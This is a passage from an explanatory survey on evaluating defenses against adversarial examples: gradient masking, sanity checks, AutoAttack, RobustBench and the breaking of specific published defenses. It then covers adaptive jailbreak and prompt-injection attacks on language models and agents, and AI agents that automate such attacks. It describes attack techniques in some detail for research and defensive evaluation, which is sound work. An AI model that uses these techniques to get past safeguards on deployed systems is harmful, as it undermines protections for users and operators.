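| An attack with many steps does at least as well as one with a single step | An attacker allowed many steps could take just one | The step size is wrong, or the gradient is misleading |
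| A larger budget never helps the defender | It includes every change that the smaller budget allows | The search is missing attacks it should find |
| With an unlimited budget, the attack succeeds every time | The attacker can substitute a picture of something else | The tester has applied the attack incorrectly |
| A white-box attack does at least as well as a black-box one | A white-box attacker can also run black-box attacks | The defense is masking its gradient |
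| Doubling the number of steps changes nothing | The search should already have finished | The tester stopped too early |

Gilmer and colleagues had already named the pattern behind several of these checks. "Hardness inversion" occurs when a defense appears more robust against a strictly stronger attacker. True robustness cannot increase this way, because the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one, so an inversion means the evaluation is incomplete. In another of their examples, a paper reported higher accuracy against an untargeted attacker, who would accept any wrong label, than against a targeted one, who needed a particular label. Carlini and colleagues explained that this can happen because untargeted attacks often work by lowering the model's confidence in the right label, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in a wrong one, and the targeted search sometimes works better.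 They advised trying both kinds of attack.

The number of steps an attack needs varies widely. With the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, white-box attacks generally finish within 100 to 1,000 steps, but one defense reportedly required a million. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Slowing an attack down doesn't count as robustness. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that a defense gains nothing if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. A later version of the guide, in *adv eval paper*, allowed an exception for a defense that could guarantee that an attack would require a prohibitive amount of computation, such as 2³⁰ gradient calculations.

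Passing one of these checks is weak evidence that an evaluation is sound. An attack that follows the slope never moves against the rounding layer described earlier, so doubling its steps changes nothing and the evaluation passes that check. But the evaluation fails the unlimited-budget check, because the attack keeps failing however large a change the tester allows.

Some results are impossible whatever the attack. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same solid gray, so no model can do better than guessing. A model also can't be more accurate under attack than without one, because the attacker can always change nothing.

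Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out both impossible results in Sabre, a defense that a leading security conference accepted for 2024. Sabre's designers reported about 93% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. On a speech dataset, they reported 83.6% accuracy without an attack and 95.7% under a 20-step attack. A 100-step attack also did less damage than a single-step one. When Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and screenshots of the Sabre paper, it identified the two impossible results.

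The cause was a mistake in the test code. The designers had used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which substitutes an approximate gradient, on a preprocessing step that already had a usable gradient. This replaced a good gradient with a poor one. Carlini changed one line to remove the substitute, and accuracy on MNIST fell below 5%. With 100 attack steps instead of 7, it fell to 0%.

### Counting image by image

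An attacker can choose a different method for each image, so a tester who runs several attacks should count the model as correct on an image only if every attack fails on it. Suppose attack A fools a model on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and attack B fools it on images 4 to 7. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, which is the figure a paper would give if it reported only its strongest attack. Together, the attacks fool the model on images 1 to 7, which leaves 30%.

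Let f be 1 if the model still labels an attacked image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The tester should report

mean over images x of [ minimum over attacks a of f(a(x)) ]

which is 30% here. Taking the mean for each attack first and then the minimum gives 60%. Carlini and colleagues noted that the two figures are often close in practice, because one attack usually does nearly all the damage.

Counting this way can also reveal problems that averages don't show. If A is a white-box attack and B a black-box one, the model passes the check that white-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, because the two averages are equal. But B succeeds on images 5, 6 and 7, where A fails. If this happens often, the white-box attack needs to be improved.

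### Checklists and proofs

Carlini and colleagues called the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They thought a useless defense could probably pass every item, and noted that Mądry and colleagues' method, one of the strongest available, didn't satisfy them all. They included each item because it would have exposed mistakes in several past evaluations, so the checklist might not catch a new kind of mistake.

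They therefore asked designers to release their code and trained models so that outsiders could repeat the tests. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defenses as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-tested existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

A mathematical proof of robustness doesn't depend on how well an attack searches for adversarial examples, and Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs where they were available. But the proofs generally guaranteed robustness only for a specific set of images. In 2019, the robustness that researchers could prove was also far smaller than what the best unproven defenses seemed to offer.

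Randomized smoothing, a common way to get such a guarantee, adds random noise to an image many times and outputs the label that the model chooses most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and p₁ and p₂ cautious estimates of how often the top two labels win. Then, with high probability, no change of ℓ2 size below

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the output. Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and the top two labels win 84% and 16% of the time, the positions are about +1 and −1, so r is about 0.5.

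Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that users could easily misunderstand this guarantee. The guarantee gives a distance within which the label stays the same, but the label may be wrong. A model that labels every image "cat" would get a certificate for each one. An attacker who makes a large enough change to an image can produce an adversarial example that also has a certificate.

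The guarantee also depends on how the change is measured. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 guarantees safety only against ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.009, or roughly 2 brightness steps, compared with the usual budget of 8. It may not cover a small rotation at all. Cullen and colleagues considered the argument that partial protection is better than none, but worried that the word "guarantee" would lead people to neglect other precautions.

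This criticism applies more to deployed systems than to testing. A tester knows the correct labels and can count only the test images that the model both labels correctly and certifies. That count gives a true minimum for the model's accuracy on the test set under any attack within the stated budget. In deployment, nobody knows the correct label, and nothing forces an attacker to stay within the budget.

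### Should testers look for the worst case at all?

Carlini and colleagues responded to the failed evaluations by asking for more thorough searches for attacks, but Gilmer and colleagues doubted that this would end the failures. Calculating a model's exact accuracy under worst-case ℓp changes to its inputs is NP-hard in general. No known method does it quickly in every case, so testers rely on searches that may miss successful attacks. Three papers had already shown that a combined 18 defenses were weaker than reported, and Gilmer and colleagues expected these "cycles of falsification" to continue.

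One proposal is for researchers who care about security to start with simple attackers, who try random changes or submit the hardest ordinary images they can find. A model that can't stop these attackers won't stop an expert who can make the same changes. To measure progress, researchers could collect several families of changes that preserve an image's content, train the model on some of them, and test it on the rest. For example, they might train on rotations and noisy backgrounds and test on images with lines drawn across them. This test doesn't search for the worst case, so a masked gradient can't distort the result.

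Gilmer and colleagues admitted that testing with random changes was "unlikely to be a panacea", since such changes fool models less often than changes designed to do so. Carlini and colleagues recommended similar tests, including random rotations and noise, for defenses that claim to improve robustness in general, but only in addition to a worst-case search.

Which test is better depends on the claim. The owner of a copyright filter, whose attackers don't need to hide their changes, would learn more from a test on unfamiliar transformations than from an ℓp search. But if a designer claims that no change within ε can fool a model, good results on rotated images don't support the claim. Establishing it requires a proof, and only a search within ε can refute it.

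The early failures also had less to do with NP-hardness than Gilmer and colleagues' argument suggests. Attackers often needed only simple repairs to existing attacks, which the original testers could have made with the computers they had. More careful work could prevent many such mistakes, although testers could never be sure they had found them all.

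## Did evaluations improve after 2019?

Designers did begin to test their defenses more seriously. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that almost none had used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all did by early 2020. Three of the four authors had worked on the 2019 guide. To find out whether the better-tested defenses were robust, they picked thirteen from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They circumvented all thirteen and found that most added no robustness.

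The thirteen defenses weren't a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues chose them to cover as many different ideas as possible. But they reported on every defense they chose. Nearly all the designers had tried an adaptive attack. Often, though, they reused one that someone else had adapted to an earlier defense, without considering what the new defense required. The successful attacks used only already well-known techniques.

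### Two of the thirteen

The k-Winners-Take-All defense hid the gradient on purpose. It keeps only the largest values in each network layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values are kept, so the network's scores change abruptly. The defense's designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the usual ℓ∞ budget when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone.

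The designers had run gradient attacks of only 20 to 40 steps. Their black-box test used images made for a separately trained copy of the network, but two such copies can differ a great deal internally, and these attacks are often weak. They hadn't tried an attack that queries the defended model directly. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, they found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, like a staircase. The gradient at any point describes only the stair the image is on, so they averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step of the attack, which revealed the slope of the whole staircase.

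Another defense, The Odds are Odd, tries to detect adversarial images by adding random noise to an image and measuring how much the model's scores shift. It assumes that noise disturbs adversarial images more than ordinary ones. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the detection rate to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flags ordinary images.

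Earlier attacks on this defense had the wrong objective. Some produced images that the model only just misclassified, so a little noise changed the answer and the detector flagged them. Others made the model far more confident in the wrong label than it ever is about an ordinary picture, which the detector also flagged. The designers' own attack sensibly averaged over the noise, but it still maximized the usual loss, which rewards overconfidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered a picture of, say, a cat until the model's raw scores for it matched those for an ordinary picture of a dog. That alone cut detection to 17%, and averaging over the noise as well brought it to zero.

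Neither repair would have worked on the other defense. Matching a dog's scores doesn't help an attacker whose gradient is useless, and the detector's designers had already tried averaging. Another of the thirteen defenses took the logarithm of an exponential, which mathematically changes nothing but made the gradients unstable, and removing that step broke the defense. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

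### AutoAttack

A month later, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed automating as much of the evaluation as possible. They had noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guide could get their evaluations wrong, and blamed the need to tune every attack by hand. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and has no settings for the tester to choose.

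Two of the four are versions of projected gradient descent. They start with large steps, halve the step size when progress stalls, and then continue from the best image found so far. One uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a new one, which for a correctly labelled image is

−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the model's three highest raw scores. If these are 10, 5 and 0, the loss is −0.5. If the model multiplies all its scores by 100, the loss is still −0.5, so inflated scores of the kind that protected defensive distillation can't flatten the gradient. Croce and Hein found the old problem in a newer CIFAR-10 defense, where the ordinary loss had a gradient of zero for almost every pixel value.

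The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth is a black-box attack that makes up to 5,000 queries and needs no gradient. Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to break, so AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it, as the 2019 guide had advised.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10% lower. They presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

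Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They run AutoAttack on each model themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures. They exclude models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimization procedure on each input. Those features had caused many of the earlier failures, and no standard test handles them reliably. The leaderboard's numbers are therefore trustworthy partly because it excludes the defenses that are hardest to test, a bias that Croce and colleagues acknowledged.

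### Where a fixed test fails

AutoAttack is still a fixed test, so it can overestimate a defense's robustness even if nobody designed the defense to evade it. One recent family of defenses gives the model an extra "dummy" label for each real one and converts any dummy answer back to the real label, so an attack that only changes the answer from "cat" to "dummy cat" fails. AutoAttack measured 58.61% accuracy for one such defense on CIFAR-10. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026), an attack that accounts for the dummy labels lowered this by 26.6 points, using less than 2% as many steps as AutoAttack.

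A defense that combines predictions from several resolutions of the same image had a similar history. Its designers reported 48% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 labels. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes an adaptive attack that reduced that accuracy to 14%.

Croce and colleagues expected this problem and invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. The leaderboard lists both the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy anyone has measured, and the difference can be large enough to reverse a claim. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) took the leading CIFAR-10 model and added a filter that suppresses small variations in its internal values. They reported a record accuracy of 75.28%, up from 73.71%. When testers substituted an approximate gradient for the filter, a technique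 Athalye and colleagues had used in 2018, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly lower than without the filter.

The correction hasn't reached everyone. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still described this as the most robust model and gave its accuracy as 75.28%.

### The best result on CIFAR-10

Once MeanSparse's score is corrected, the top entry on RobustBench for the usual CIFAR-10 budget has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The entry dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. Mądry and colleagues' method has 44.04% robust accuracy on the same leaderboard. The gain of almost 30 points came largely from scaling up adversarial training, with larger networks and, for the top model, 300 million synthetic training images.

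Better testing makes it fairly certain that this progress on the standard problem is real. But the best model still fails on more than a quarter of the images. Bunzel counted 98 defended models on this leaderboard, the newest of which was two years old.

Defended models lose less accuracy on clean images than they used to, but they still lose some. Bunzel compared them with ordinary models of the same or similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 points. The top defended model is 5.8 points below the best ordinary classifier, which gets 99.5% of clean images right. By the break-even calculation used earlier for the two invented models, the top defended model would make fewer mistakes than that classifier only if attacks made up more than about 7% of inputs and the attackers kept to the standard rules.

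### The same mistake with language models

Much of the field has since moved from image classifiers to large language models, where it mainly studies jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer has tried to block. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model reads while working for someone else.

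Most designers of defenses against these attacks went back to testing the way people had before 2018. They used fixed lists of attack texts or weak automated searches that weren't adapted to the defense. In October 2025, researchers re-tested twelve recent defenses with attacks tailored to each one and put much more effort into the attacks. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

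The original scores had mainly shown that old attacks didn't work on new defenses, as with Carlini's toy cipher. A convincing test also needs an attacker who can search for a long time. The 90% figure refutes the claim that these defenses were nearly unbreakable, but it doesn't estimate how often criminals would succeed, since few of them would have the knowledge or patience for such attacks.

*AutoDojo* (2026) found a similar pattern for agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. Of the ten prompt-injection defenses it covers, five kept the success rate of a standard set of attacks close to zero on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an older model. An attack that adapted to the defense had some success against four of those five. The exception was Progent, which limits what the agent is allowed to do with its tools. Such a defense can work even when the attacker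 fools the model, which may be why some defenses built into the surrounding system held up better.

Adaptive testing still isn't routine. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agent security use a fixed attack strategy. Most also leave out the false-alarm rate, so a reader can't tell whether a defense that stops 95% of attacks also blocks 40% of legitimate actions.

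Some of the confusion is over the word "adaptive". *PIPETTE* (2026) points out that machine-learning researchers use it for an attacker who knows how the defense works, while security researchers use it for one who keeps trying and learns from each response. A paper can therefore report an evaluation that is adaptive in the security sense even if nobody designed an attack against its defense.

### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

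Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that more careful testing won't be enough, because the problems have become harder to define. Anyone can check whether a classifier has called a cat a dog, but deciding whether a model's answer is "harmful" takes judgment, and non-experts have trouble telling whether a set of dangerous instructions would work.

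There is also no obvious equivalent of ε. An image attack has to stay close to the original picture, because a model that labels a picture of a dog "dog" has made no mistake. A harmful answer from a language model is harmful whatever the user typed, so researchers usually let the attacker type anything.

These problems make attacks harder to find. With images, an attacker can follow the gradient, and automated attacks outperform people. Text is made of separate words with no small steps between them, and in early 2025 people were still better than programs at finding the worst inputs. A designer who wants to run a strong adaptive attack may therefore have to hire experts.

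Scoring the results is also difficult. Researchers often have a second language model judge whether an answer is harmful. A defense that ran the same judge on every answer and blocked whatever it flagged would get a perfect score, even if it let through harmful answers that the judge missed. A model that refused every request would also look perfectly safe. And when a company silently updates the model behind its product, researchers can't repeat earlier tests.

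Not every new problem has all these difficulties. Rando and colleagues acknowledged that prompt injection often has a clear measure of success, since an agent either sends the attacker's email or doesn't. Progent's result also suggests that at least some defenses can be based on a clear principle.

They recorded four objections to their view:

- Researchers are finally working on real security problems, and real problems are messier. Nobody needs to solve a toy version first.
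- Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs and doesn't have to label everything correctly. Rando and colleagues replied that there are many ways to convey the same dangerous information.
- Several imperfect layers of defense may reduce the risk enough. They agreed that this protects users, but thought it also made systems too complicated and secretive for outsiders to test.
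- Newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accepted this for typical attacks but saw little improvement against the worst ones.

For practical security, the argument about layers is the strongest. Extra checks like those Apruzzese and colleagues described at Facebook lower an attacker's chances whether or not anyone can measure the model's robustness.

Rando and colleagues presented the paper at ICML in 2026 under a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. In the abstract, which hardly changed, they still warn only that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress", a weaker claim than the title's.

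### A case for toy problems

Rando and colleagues suggested that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real security risk or to advance scientific understanding. They thought an attack on a vaguely defined problem could be worth publishing if the danger was clear, but that scientific work should stick to small, formal problems, as the ℓp research had.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They attributed the slow progress on images partly to researchers pursuing better scores without rigorous shared tests, and feared the same would happen with language models. They wanted researchers to break the problem into simpler parts that different groups could measure and compare.

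The toy problem that Gilmer and colleagues criticized can still be useful, even if no attacker follows its rules, because it lets testers find small errors. Everyone on RobustBench uses the same images and the same ε, so testers could show that MeanSparse's record was about two points too high. An error that small would be very hard to find in a score for harmfulness.

It doesn't answer Gilmer and colleagues' other complaint, that solutions to the toy problem might not carry over to real attacks. Schwinn and colleagues recognized that simplified objectives could leave a gap between research and reality. Rando and colleagues argued that researchers who can't solve a carefully limited problem have little hope of solving the broader one. Their argument is plausible for defenses that try to make the model itself robust, but less so for a defense like Progent, which limits the damage a fooled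 model can do.

### Can AI do the testing?

If every adaptive attack requires an expert, there won't be enough experts to test every defense. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work instead. The agents tried to break defenses against adversarial examples, some written as exercises for students and others taken from real research projects. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defenses.

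Success on the exercises was a poor predictor of success on real defenses. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 75% of the exercises and the newer Claude Opus 4 solved 79%, but Sonnet broke 13% of the real defenses and Opus broke 30%. Research code is usually messier than a homework problem, and an agent has to understand it before it can attack the defense.

Even 37% is hard to reconcile with the 2020 view that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. The best result on real defenses had risen quickly, from 21% in the March 2025 preprint of *AutoAdvExBench* to 37% in the conference version four months later. The models tested are now well out of date, so current agents can probably break more defenses. *Claudini* (2026) argues that attacks devised by automated research agents should now be the minimum test for any new defense.
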